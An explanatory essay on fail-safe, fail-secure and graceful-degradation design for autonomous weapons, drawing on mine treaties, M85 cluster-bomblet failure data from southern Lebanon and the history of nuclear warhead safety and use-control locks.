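# Fail-safe, fail-secure and graceful degradation in autonomous weapons

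## What the design terms mean and what each one needs

Fail-safe design deals with what a machine does after something in it goes wrong. Designers can often choose beforehand whether it stops in a position where it hurts nobody, stays locked so that a stranger cannot use it, or keeps going with less power and fewer functions. Trains, lifts, aircraft and nuclear reactors all rely on such choices. Armed forces now also use weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, and some of these weapons depend on software trained on examples. Engineers and diplomats propose familiar remedies for them, such as an off switch, a self-destruct device or a cautious fallback mode. How well each remedy works in these weapons depends on what it requires.

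### Stopping, locking and carrying on

In a *fail-safe* design, a failure leads to a state that does little or no harm. The air brake on a train is a classic example. Compressed air in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe splits or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure drops and air stored on each carriage applies the brakes, stopping the train even if nobody has noticed the fault.

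The meaning of "safe" is less obvious for an electric door lock, which must end up either open or shut in a power cut. Open is safe for the people inside, who may be escaping the fire that cut the power. Shut keeps thieves out, and engineers call this choice *fail-secure*, meaning that the failure leaves the system locked against unauthorised use or access. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *fail safe* system protects specified data, property and life but may suffer a breach of security, while a *fail secure* system keeps its secure state but its failure may still do damage. A door lock cannot be both fail-safe and fail-secure, but a weapon sometimes can, since a weapon that no longer works is harmless to bystanders and of little use to whoever picks it up.

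Neither idea helps an aircraft at 10,000 metres, because it can't safely switch everything off. Airliners therefore have more than one engine and can keep flying if one fails. This is *fault tolerance*, the ability to keep working correctly after a part has failed, usually through spare or duplicate parts. Airliners also show *graceful degradation*, which means losing performance step by step after a failure instead of all at once. After losing an engine, for example, an airliner climbs more slowly. NIST defines a closely related term, *fail soft*, as the selective shutdown of non-essential functions.

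Spares help only against failures that do not affect all of them at once. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, points out that identical copies work well against physical faults because hardware components tend to break independently. A persistent design mistake is present in every copy, so guarding against it requires versions that separate teams have designed independently.

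Some writers say "elegant degradation", usually as another name for graceful degradation. The phrase can also mean nearly the opposite, where a machine under repeated stress keeps working at full quality while it weakens inside, then suddenly breaks. Avižienis and colleagues similarly warn that a fault-tolerant system can compensate for broken parts so smoothly that it hides a gradual loss of spares until none are left. Degradation is therefore graceful in a way that matters to an operator only if the operator can tell it is happening.

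For weapons, the most important choice is whether the system stops or carries on, and some engineers now question the traditional rule. In *Software-Defined Defence*, an August white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe that rule as fail-stop, in which the system halts when it meets conditions it has not been validated for. They argue that in defence and crisis management it is often better to continue in a degraded state, because "inaction can itself be a mission failure". They want systems that can adjust their risk tolerance during a mission.

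The white paper argues a position and reports no trial of such a weapon. Its phrase about inaction conflates two reasons for carrying on, only one of which is safety. An aircraft with a dead engine keeps flying because stopping would kill the people aboard, while an attack drone with a failing sensor might keep going because turning back would waste the sortie. For the drone, accepting more risk mid-mission means a higher chance of hitting the wrong thing when its equipment is least reliable. Sofia and colleagues also recommend that when the operator's control lapses, for instance because the connection is lost, the system should switch to a fallback that its designers specified in advance, cautious by default, and return control to the operator as soon as it can. In a weapon, this recommendation conflicts with the one to accept more risk mid-mission.

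### Autonomous weapons and learned software

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is in substance the definition in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon attacks when the readings match a general profile of a target, such as a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The definition covers mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until a target appears) and the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles. It does not require artificial intelligence, and it excludes drones that only navigate by themselves.

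Diplomats in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed on similar wording. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The group's final report of September 2026 also characterises these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In an automatic United Nations transcript of the closing session, the chair says the wording depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a weapon with an autonomous mode is covered even if its makers intended the mode only for emergencies.

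Machine learning changes what a failure looks like. In a programmed component, an engineer has written the rule, such as treating an object as a missile if it approaches the ship faster than a certain speed and below a certain height. A tester can read that rule and check the output against it. To make a learned component, developers collect thousands of labelled examples and use a training procedure to adjust the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. Nobody wrote the rules the finished model uses to distinguish a tank from a bus, and a tester can't simply read them off the numbers. Such a component can also give a wrong answer when nothing is broken. It might label a bus at dusk as an armoured vehicle while every chip is working and the program is running as its developers built it. A self-test would not detect the error, and a second copy of the same model would repeat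 it. Sofia and colleagues observe that existing safety standards do not address behaviour that is learned rather than written as rules. The ICRC is particularly worried about software that continues to change after activation, because the user may then be unable to predict or explain what it does.

### Three conditions

Whatever the machine, a fail-safe works only if three things are true:

- A safe state exists. There is some condition the system can fall back to in which its risk is acceptable. (The Pentagon has its own definition of the term for unmanned weapons.)
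- Something detects the failure in time.
- The move to the safe state works, even under attack.

The train brake meets all of them with little machinery. A stationary train is nearly always safer than a runaway one. The drop in pressure is both the failure and its signal, so the brake needs no separate detector that could break. The air that applies the brakes is already stored on board. Engineers like this kind of design because the failure itself triggers the remedy. Somebody could still sabotage the brake, but cutting the pipe, the obvious way to do it, stops the train.

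Designers of most electronic systems have to build each of these things separately. The vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues helps to explain what "in time" means. A *fault* is a cause, such as a defect in a circuit or a mistake in a program, and may lie dormant for years. Once active, it produces an *error*, which is a wrong state inside the system. A *failure* occurs when the error reaches the outside and the system stops delivering the service it should. A detector has to catch the error before it leads to a failure or, at the latest, before the failure does its damage. If a weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, the time for detection runs from the misclassification to the release of the munition, and possibly a little longer if the munition can still turn away.

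Detectors can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The machinery that carries out the fallback can fail as well, so the same paper calls fault tolerance recursive, because designers must protect the protective mechanism too. Familiar examples of such failures are a self-destruct timer with a flat battery and a stop command sent over the radio link that has just gone down.

### The arithmetic of coverage

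Engineers express how well a safety mechanism works as its *coverage*, the share of failures that it detects and handles. Formally it is a conditional probability: given that a fault or error of a certain class has occurred, how likely is the mechanism to be effective? Write *p* for the probability that a dangerous failure occurs on a mission and *c* for the coverage. If every failure that the mechanism handles is harmless and every other one does harm, then

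harmful failures per mission = *p* × (1 − *c*)

If a weapon fails dangerously once in 1,000 missions and coverage is 0.9, a dangerous failure goes unchecked in one mission in 10,000 (0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001). With coverage of 0.99, that falls to one in 100,000. Raising coverage from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore reduces unchecked failures as much as making the weapon itself ten times more reliable.

Coverage depends on both detection and the fallback, so a weakness in either lowers it. Suppose a detector catches 99 failures in 100, but the shutdown it triggers works only nine times in ten because the enemy is jamming the signal. Coverage is then 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, and about 1.1 missions in 10,000 go wrong. Despite its excellent detector, this system does no better than a mediocre one with a coverage of 0.9. Where no safe state exists, *c* is zero and the mechanism makes no difference.

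Finding the value of *c* is a harder problem, because a measured value holds only for the class of failures it was measured on. Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways a mechanism can fall short. Engineers may have built it badly, or built it well but for the wrong list of faults. The second is much more likely with learned software. A test team can cut a wire or simulate a dead sensor thousands of times and count how often the system copes, but it has no comparable way to sample the scenes that will mislead a model, because nobody knows which they are. The formula also gives only an average, and when every weapon runs identical software, the failures may all happen at once (common-cause failure).

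The formula omits false alarms, which often determine whether people leave the mechanism switched on. If the detector also stops one healthy mission in 100, 1,000 missions will include about ten needless stops and a single real failure. A more sensitive detector usually catches more failures but also causes more needless stops. A factory can tolerate ten needless stops, but a crew that depends on the weapon for protection may not be able to.

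### Why weapons are a harder case

In most machines, harm is a sign of malfunction. An industrial press is not supposed to close on a hand, and a light beam in front of it can stop that from happening. But a weapon that destroys a lorry does physically the same thing whether the lorry is carrying shells or refugees, so no gauge of pressure or voltage can distinguish the two events. The error is in the software's identification of the lorry. Detecting it therefore requires something outside the component that erred: a different kind of sensor, a person, or a boundary that holds regardless of the software's output.

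The usual way of grading failures is also hard to apply to weapons. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and they call a failure minor if its harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service. For a lift or a signal box, most people would roughly agree on both quantities. For a weapon, whether a failure is minor depends on who is judging. The benefit of correct service is destruction, which one side values and the other suffers, and civilians caught between them get no benefit to set against the harm.

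Reliability figures normally describe unintended faults, whose timing nobody chooses. An adversary, as Sofia and colleagues put it, will look for exactly the conditions that testing missed, using false sensor signals, decoys, electronic interference or corrupted training data. This raises *p* and lowers *c* in the formula. To use invented figures, if dangerous failures rise from one mission in 1,000 to one in 100 and coverage drops from 0.9 to 0.5, harmful failures rise from one mission in 10,000 to one in 200. That is a fiftyfold increase with no change to the weapon. An enemy can also exploit the fallback. If a weapon shuts down whenever its sensors disagree, the enemy has a reason to make them disagree, and the weapon's owners have a reason to disable the shutdown.

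Stopping can also kill people on one's own side. A gun that defends a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile. Sailors can die if it holds fire on a doubtful reading and the missile is real, but firing can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. The ICRC notes that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons now in use (mines are the large exception) and can intervene, and that most of these weapons are used where there are no civilians. Those arrangements make a wrong shot less likely and less harmful, but they do not create a safe state for a ship under attack. Holding fire is much safer for a drone searching for vehicles far from its own troops, because the result is usually no worse than a missed target.

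## Mines and bomblets built to go dead

Mines are the oldest autonomous weapons still in use. A soldier or sailor lays one and leaves, and whoever comes along later sets it off. Nobody is there to notice a mistake and call off the attack, so designers have to build any safety feature into the weapon. Governments first required such features by law in 1907, for weapons at sea.

### The 1907 rules

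In 1907, the usual naval mine floated below the surface on an anchored cable and exploded when a ship's hull touched it. If the cable broke, the mine could drift into a shipping lane and sink a neutral merchant ship, perhaps after the war was over. Under Hague Convention VIII of that year, an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A mine without an anchor must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

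Simple machinery can do all of this. Tension in an anchored mine's cable can keep the firing mechanism armed, so the mine disarms if the cable breaks, much as a train stops if its brake pipe breaks. A torpedo can't detect a miss, but its designers can make it disarm when it runs out of fuel. An unanchored mine has no cable to break or fuel to run out, so it needs a timer to disarm it.

The convention has large gaps. A government whose mines fell short of the standard only had to convert them "as soon as possible". The rules apply only if every country in the war has joined, and according to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, they have never strictly applied in any war since. They also don't cover modern influence mines, which respond to a passing ship's magnetism or sound rather than contact. The study still concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten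 rules that bind states through long practice.

### Thirty days and 120 days

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, set numerical limits for land mines. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations status list, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

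The protocol distinguishes three ways for a mine to go dead. In self-destruction, a device attached to the mine destroys it. In self-neutralisation, a built-in device makes the mine inoperable. In self-deactivation, an essential part, such as the battery, runs out permanently. A draining battery is an attractive backup because it needs no command or moving parts.

The protocol's technical annex sets reliability standards for antipersonnel mines that aircraft, guns or rockets scatter from a distance, and for other antipersonnel mines outside fenced and monitored areas. Designers must build them so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, and with both mechanisms no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

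Take 10,000 mines that just meet this standard. After 30 days, 9,000 have destroyed themselves and 1,000 have not. After 120 days only 10 may still work, so the backup has to stop 990 of the 1,000 that were left. In terms of coverage, the self-destruct device needs 0.9 and the backup 0.99:

10,000 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.99) = 10

A factory that tests the two mechanisms separately can multiply the results like this only if the mechanisms fail independently. Suppose it finds that 1% of batteries last longer than 120 days, or 100 batteries in 10,000 mines. If these are distributed at random, about 90 will be in mines that have already blown up and 10 in mines that have not, which meets the standard. But a single electronic fault might both stop the self-destruct timer and slow the drain on the battery. In the worst case, all 100 long-lived batteries would be among the 1,000 mines that failed to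 self-destruct. That would leave 100 live mines, ten times the limit, even though each mechanism had passed its own test.

The annex prescribes no test for any of this. The protocol is also looser about anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance. It requires both a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and sets no percentage or number of days.

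### The M85 in southern Lebanon

Some of the best evidence of how a self-destruct mechanism performs in war comes from the M85, an Israeli bomblet weighing just under 300 grams. One type of artillery shell carries 49 of them and releases them above the target, and each should explode on landing. A bomblet that fails to explode (a dud) can still go off when somebody disturbs it, so in practice it acts as a mine, although it is not strictly one.

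Israel Military Industries developed the M85 because older American bomblets left so many duds. As the M85 arms itself in the air, it lights a slow-burning delay. If the bomblet does not explode on impact, the delay should set it off a few seconds later. In 2003 British commanders in Iraq assumed that 0.74% would fail. According to the mine-clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid, producers' tests showed failure rates as low as 1%, which persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy the bomblets.

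Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah in 2006. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) used the strike sites to measure how often the bomblets had failed. King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern advised Norwegian People's Aid on policy.

Israel had not released figures for how many bomblets it fired or where, so the researchers worked from the shells. Each one drops an empty casing and a separate base unit near its target. Clearance teams searched the ground, including below the surface, and the researchers counted these remains, multiplied the number of shells by 49 and compared the result with the number of duds. They left out shells that had opened too low or not at all, since the bomblets were not to blame for those failures. Three sites gave firm results:

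| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | at most 4 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together that is 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or about 11%. A failure rate of 1% would have produced about four.

The sample of three sites is small and biased, because the researchers heard about a strike only if somebody had reported duds there. But the bias is too weak to explain the result. If the true rate were 1%, a shell that left any duds would leave between one and two on average, and the one at Bafliyah left six. Another clearance group, Mines Advisory Group, estimated only 1.5 to 3% at a different site after a partial search, and it expected a full search to find more. The news agency IPS reported independent findings of 5 to 10%.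 The evidence against a 1% rate is much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure. Conditions also favoured a low dud rate, since the bomblets were fairly new and well stored, professional crews fired them, and they fell mostly on hard ground.

The backup did so little partly because it was not independent of the impact fuze. The delay works only if the bomblet has finished arming, and it fires the same detonator. Anything that interrupts arming, such as a collision in the air, therefore disables both fuzes, as does a faulty detonator. About half the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon were fully armed, so both fuzes had failed. The other half had not finished arming, so the backup could not work.

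In a Norwegian trial in 2006, 130 of 9,408 bomblets failed to explode on impact. The backup then set off 26 of them, leaving 104 duds, or 1.11%. The backup could work only in bomblets that had armed, and just 35 of the 130 had, so its reliability was 74%, on a very small sample. It set off only 20% of all the bomblets that failed on impact. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38%. The low figure that impressed buyers came almost entirely from the impact fuze, which worked well on the hard gravel of the test range.

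### What the makers and armies replied

In a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, Israel Military Industries put the M85's "hazardous dud rate" at 0.06%, against 20 to 40% for American bomblets. The company's figure covers only armed duds, while the American figures cover all duds. Counting only armed duds, the rate at the Lebanese sites was still about 5%, some 80 times the company's figure. The company also said that a safety mechanism prevented people from arming a dud by accident. Norwegian researchers tested whether unarmed duds were harmless by running them in cement mixers for up to half an hour each, to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected no explosions, but 18 of 93 M85s went off.

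Another objection was that nobody could calculate a failure rate without Israel's firing records. Any shell that the searchers overlooked would make the bomblets seem less reliable than they were. But for the 17 duds south-east of Aytarun to represent a 1% failure rate, about 35 shells would have had to open over the site. The teams found the remains of three, plus one that had never opened. Switzerland argued that it had modified its own M85s, but King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not affect most of the causes of failure. Britain's Ministry of Defence combined its failure rate of 0.74% from acceptance tests with 2.3% from a 2005 trial to get 1.9%.

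The M85's defenders were right that it left fewer duds than the bomblets it was meant to improve on. The UN-backed mine action centre in southern Lebanon considered 25% a realistic failure rate for all bomblet types combined, most of which were older American models. Human Rights Watch reported that two of those models failed 3 to 14% of the time even in tests. King and colleagues accept that the M85 did significantly better, but they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the self-destruct device and how much from newer and more careful manufacture. The Norwegian trial suggests that the device contributed little.

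Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) cites Lithuania's notice of withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty as an example of renewed claims that better self-destruct mechanisms now "minimize humanitarian concerns". The charity, which campaigns for the treaty, responds that no new cluster munition on the market or in development changes the M85 findings in any important way. It adds that even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, where Israel fired some four million bomblets of all kinds.

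### What the treaties require now

Some governments had wanted the cluster munitions treaty to exempt any bomblet with a self-destruct device, or any with a failure rate below about 1%. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) does neither. It exempts a munition that scatters explosive submunitions only if it meets all of these criteria:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
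- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 is far too light and too numerous to be legal under the treaty, and it has no sensor for finding a target. The limit on numbers keeps duds few even if many submunitions fail, so the treaty does not depend on a failure rate that nobody can verify. The treaty also requires each submunition to detect a target. A submunition that finds and attacks its own target is an autonomous weapon, so this class of munition must be autonomous to be legal. The treaty sets no standard for how accurately the sensor must distinguish one object from another.

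Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect in March 2025. It was the first country to leave, and 124 members remain, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans all antipersonnel mines, in 2025 and 2026. They cited the threat from Russia and were the first countries to leave, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an Agence France-Presse report. Ukraine is still a party but regards its obligations as suspended while it is fighting Russia. The Canadian government, the UN and some lawyers say the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

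All five countries that left the Ottawa Convention are still parties to Amended Protocol II, and its 30-day and 120-day limits matter more for them now than when they had no antipersonnel mines to lay. Poland is moving to acquire almost 15 million, according to the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. If Poland laid them all outside fenced areas, the protocol's annex would allow about 1.5 million to remain after 30 days and about 15,000 to be live after 120. Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, says the country will lay mines only under a realistic threat of Russian aggression, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*.

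The exception for fenced areas may matter more than the percentages. Antipersonnel mines that troops lay by hand inside a marked, fenced and monitored area need no timer, provided the army clears them before leaving. If enemy action forces the army out, it no longer has to guard or clear them under the protocol. Mines that never expire could then be left unguarded in territory the enemy now controls.

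Amended Protocol II does not cover Lithuania's cluster munitions. It covers munitions designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes near or touches them. No percentage or time limit applies to the cluster munitions, but the general law of armed conflict does, including its ban on indiscriminate attacks.

### What a time limit can do

A timer removes the need to detect a failure, which is the hardest of the three fail-safe conditions for a weapon to meet. It shuts down every mine after the same period, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so it doesn't have to assess targets or faults. An enemy can't jam it by radio. The state it puts the mine in is more or less safe. A dead mine can't attack anyone, although self-destruction is itself an explosion and a mine with a flat battery still contains its charge. The move to that state can also fail, as happened with the M85.

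A timer also disables every mine that still works, in effect treating it as faulty. An army can accept this if it can lay new mines, but a ship's crew could not accept a defensive gun that shut itself off at a fixed hour, whatever was approaching.

Timers can greatly reduce the time that mines stay live. If a mine-day is one live mine for one day, 10,000 mines without timers add up to 36.5 million mine-days over ten years. If the same number of mines just meet the annex, with the self-destruct devices firing on day 30, the batteries dying on day 120 and the last 10 mines staying live throughout, the total is about 425,000, a reduction of almost 99%. But 300,000 of the remaining mine-days fall in the first 30 days, when every mine is working as designed and a mine with a timer is as dangerous to a farmer as one without.

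In March 2026 Iranian media published pictures of munitions near the city of Shiraz. Weapons experts told the investigative group Bellingcat that they appeared to be American Gator anti-vehicle mines, which have self-destruct timers that run for hours, days or weeks. One reportedly killed a man who picked it up near his car, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'*. US Central Command declined to tell CBS News whether the United States had used them. The mines react when a large vehicle disturbs their magnetic field, and Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that other types of vehicle could also set them off. A shorter timer would have reduced the number of people who came across the mines, but it would not have enabled them to distinguish a tank from a lorry.

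The same applies to proposals that autonomous weapons should deactivate themselves after a set time. A loitering munition that shuts down after half an hour can do no more harm after that, but until then the timer does not make it any less likely to mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle.

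## Nuclear warheads: safe in accidents, locked against misuse

A nuclear warhead starts out inert, unlike a mine with a timer, which starts out armed and later goes dead. Its designers have to keep it inert for decades, even through fires, crashes and thefts, yet it must work at short notice if a national leader orders its use. No other weapon has received as much fail-safe and fail-secure engineering, and the principles behind that work are public.

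### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states what people in the US nuclear weapons programme call the "always/never rule": a warhead must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. The two demands conflict, because any switch that can block an accidental explosion can also jam and block a deliberate one. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, wanted to add a sensing switch to missile warheads. The Army objected that the switch would make the warheads less reliable, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a Sandia engineer's history and defence of the safety programme.

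A hypothetical example shows why the engineers wanted the switches anyway. Suppose each switch blocks 999 accidental signals in 1,000 but jams in one launch in 100. Two independent switches in a row let through one accidental signal in a million, and the warhead still works in 98% of launches (0.99 × 0.99). Adding the second switch cuts the accidental signals that get through by a factor of a thousand and lowers reliability by about one percentage point, which is an excellent trade-off as long as the jamming figure is right.

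The earliest bombs needed few such switches, because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. Five bombers crashed or dropped their weapons in 1950 alone, with no risk of a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s manufacturers began sealing the nuclear material inside the warhead, which made weapons quicker to use and safer for the people handling them. Switches then had to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, because the material was no longer kept apart.

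In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell out. One came down on its parachute, much as it would have in an attack. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, was still set to "safe". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, pointed out in a 1969 memo that other bombs had flown with the same switch in the wrong position because of a short circuit or human error. Sensors that respond to acceleration or air pressure also gave little protection, because a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft moves much like one dropped on purpose.

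### The 1968 criteria

Officials first tried to decide what risk the public would accept. One Pentagon study assumed that people would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes, and proposed a limit of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, different agencies' figures were not comparable, because some applied to a single weapon and others to the whole stockpile, and some included the probability of the accident itself.

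Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the matter in 1968. His criteria limit the probability that malfunctioning components cause a premature nuclear detonation before the warhead receives its arming signal:

- In normal storage and operation, it must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime.
- In an accident or other abnormal conditions, it must not exceed one in a million per event.

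Walske also required warheads to be "one-point safe". If a crash or fire sets off the conventional explosive at a single point, the probability of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million. The current rule counts any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT as a nuclear detonation.

The accident criterion assumes that an accident has already happened, so reducing the number of plane crashes does not help to meet it. In the terms used for coverage, it sets no limit on *p* and requires *c* to be at least 0.999999.

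No accident record could confirm such a figure. A common statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Thirty crashes without a nuclear explosion therefore rule out only rates above about 10%, and supporting a claim of one in a million would take three million crashes. Sandia's safety group recognised in the late 1960s that there had been too few accidents to calculate anything useful, and that the range of possible accidents was too wide to test.

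The group then studied how components behave in a disaster, and the results shocked even its own engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact could force a switch closed. The engineers displayed charred parts in a room they called the "burned board room", which they showed to their managers and visiting defence officials.

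They then changed the design so that the safety claim would depend on a few properties they could measure. Training slides from Sandia National Laboratories call this "assured safety", which means using several safety features that fail for independent reasons and need as few assumptions as possible about the accident. Engineers cannot test a device enough to show a one-in-a-million chance of failure, but they can make a good case for one in a thousand. Two such independent devices together give one in a million, and three give one in a billion.

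As with the timers and batteries in land mines, the multiplication is valid only if the devices fail independently, and Weaver concedes that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs. The famous figures come from an engineering argument, so their reliability depends on how well that assumption holds.

### Strong links and weak links

The new design is based on three principles. The first is *isolation*, in which a barrier around the parts essential for detonation keeps out stray electricity, including lightning.

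The barrier needs an opening for legitimate signals. A switch called a *strong link* closes this opening and responds only to a "unique signal", a complex pattern of long and short pulses. Engineers choose this pattern because a fire, a crash or a lightning strike is extremely unlikely to produce it, a principle called *incompatibility*. If the strong link receives any other pattern, it locks in the safe position. Older switches turned on when they received 28 volts, which damaged aircraft wiring could easily supply.

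No barrier can survive every fire, so the third principle is *inoperability*. Designers include a *weak link*, a component that the warhead needs to detonate and that fails under much less heat than the barrier and the strong link can withstand. In a fire, the weak link fails first, so the heat itself disables the warhead, just as the danger itself triggers the train brake.

Modern American warheads have two independent strong links. One opens when the weapon senses the motion expected in flight. The other needs a signal of human intent, which a person has to enter and the warhead is not allowed to store. A Sandia report, *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, describes the purpose of such a signal as "unambiguous communication of intent".

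This design meets the three fail-safe conditions unusually well. An inert warhead is a clear safe state. Nothing has to diagnose the accident, and the protection needs no power, computer or alert operator. But a warhead that cannot produce a nuclear explosion still contains conventional explosive and radioactive metal. When a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the conventional explosive in two of its bombs went off, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. A less sensitive explosive reduces that risk, but it is heavier and bulkier, so some warheads do not use it.

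### Locks and codes

Strong links protect against accidents. To stop deliberate misuse, many American weapons also have a *permissive action link*, a device that prevents arming or launch until somebody enters the correct code. This is fail-secure design, since the weapon stays locked by default. Some weapons automatically destroy their own critical components if anyone tampers with them, and crews can disable some weapons without an explosion. Engineers have considered similar measures for drones that an enemy might capture.

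The United States originally introduced the locks because it kept weapons abroad. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, says that officials worried about what host countries might do, and about Warsaw Pact troops overrunning a base before Americans could use or remove its weapons. A lock that held long enough could give soldiers time to recapture a stolen weapon. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* accordingly defines the term as allowing timely authorised use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation.

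The always/never conflict also applies to locks. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires protection against both unauthorised use and "denial of authorized use". An enemy who could trip the locks could disable the weapons without destroying them.

Commanders' fear of being locked out could also defeat the lock. According to Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of these devices, the launch code for missiles based in the United States was for years a row of zeros. If so, the lock worked as its engineers intended but provided almost no security. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. Jon Callas attributed the zeros to the need to keep the missiles available above all else. Bellovin replied that much of the resistance to the locks was political, because senior generals disliked President Kennedy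 and took his order for locks as a sign of distrust. He says real codes came into use only after Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Congress about the zeros.

### The W47 warhead

The designers of the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, misjudged how likely its mechanical safety device was to jam. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory had not made the warhead one-point safe before the United States suspended nuclear tests in 1958. It could not develop a safer explosive core without tests, so it added the device. Such devices had worked in other warheads, and the designers were confident that this one would too.

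Corrosion inside the warhead later stopped the device from moving fully to the armed position. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, say that this happened in a large number of the warheads inspectors sampled. It meant that "a large fraction" of all W47s would be duds, and the number was rising as the warheads aged. Popular histories often give the fraction as three-quarters, but the three Livermore officials give no percentage.

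Miller and colleagues were arguing against further limits on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to emphasise old failures. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who studied the same question for members of Congress, concluded in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* that the problems found in 14 designs since 1958 had little if any relevance to the reliability of the 1987 stockpile. Their dispute was over whether later warheads needed nuclear tests, and it does not affect the inspectors' findings about the W47.

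The W47's device was fail-safe, because a warhead stuck on "safe" did not endanger the submarine's crew or the port where it docked. But the Navy was sending submarines to sea with missiles whose warheads might not detonate. Every warhead had the same device and the same chemistry, so many were failing for the same reason, and a second identical device would have corroded too. No repair to the mechanism proved practical, so Livermore replaced the core with one that was one-point safe by design, after a nuclear test to certify it. The new core's safety did not depend on a moving part that could stick.

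### Fail-deadly design

A government that relies on nuclear deterrence may see failing to retaliate after an attack as the worst failure. That is the reasoning behind *fail-deadly* arrangements, in which the loss of normal control makes an attack more likely. The best-known example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. Blair (1993) described it in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it and checking key details with American officials.

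In a crisis, the Soviet general staff would activate the system by sending part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker. If equipment there lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would form a launch order. Rockets would then fly over the country's missile fields, transmitting the order directly to the missiles. In a 1984 exercise, one rocket relayed such an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched toward a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

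IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes a more cautious sequence. Once somebody had switched it on, the system would check seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear strike. If it found them but was still connected to the general staff, it would shut down after perhaps 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack. If the connection was dead, it would pass launch authority to whoever was on duty in the bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also reports that the decision would rest with one person there. In Blair's version, the small team on duty only carries out mechanical procedures, so the accounts differ on whether anyone could still refuse.

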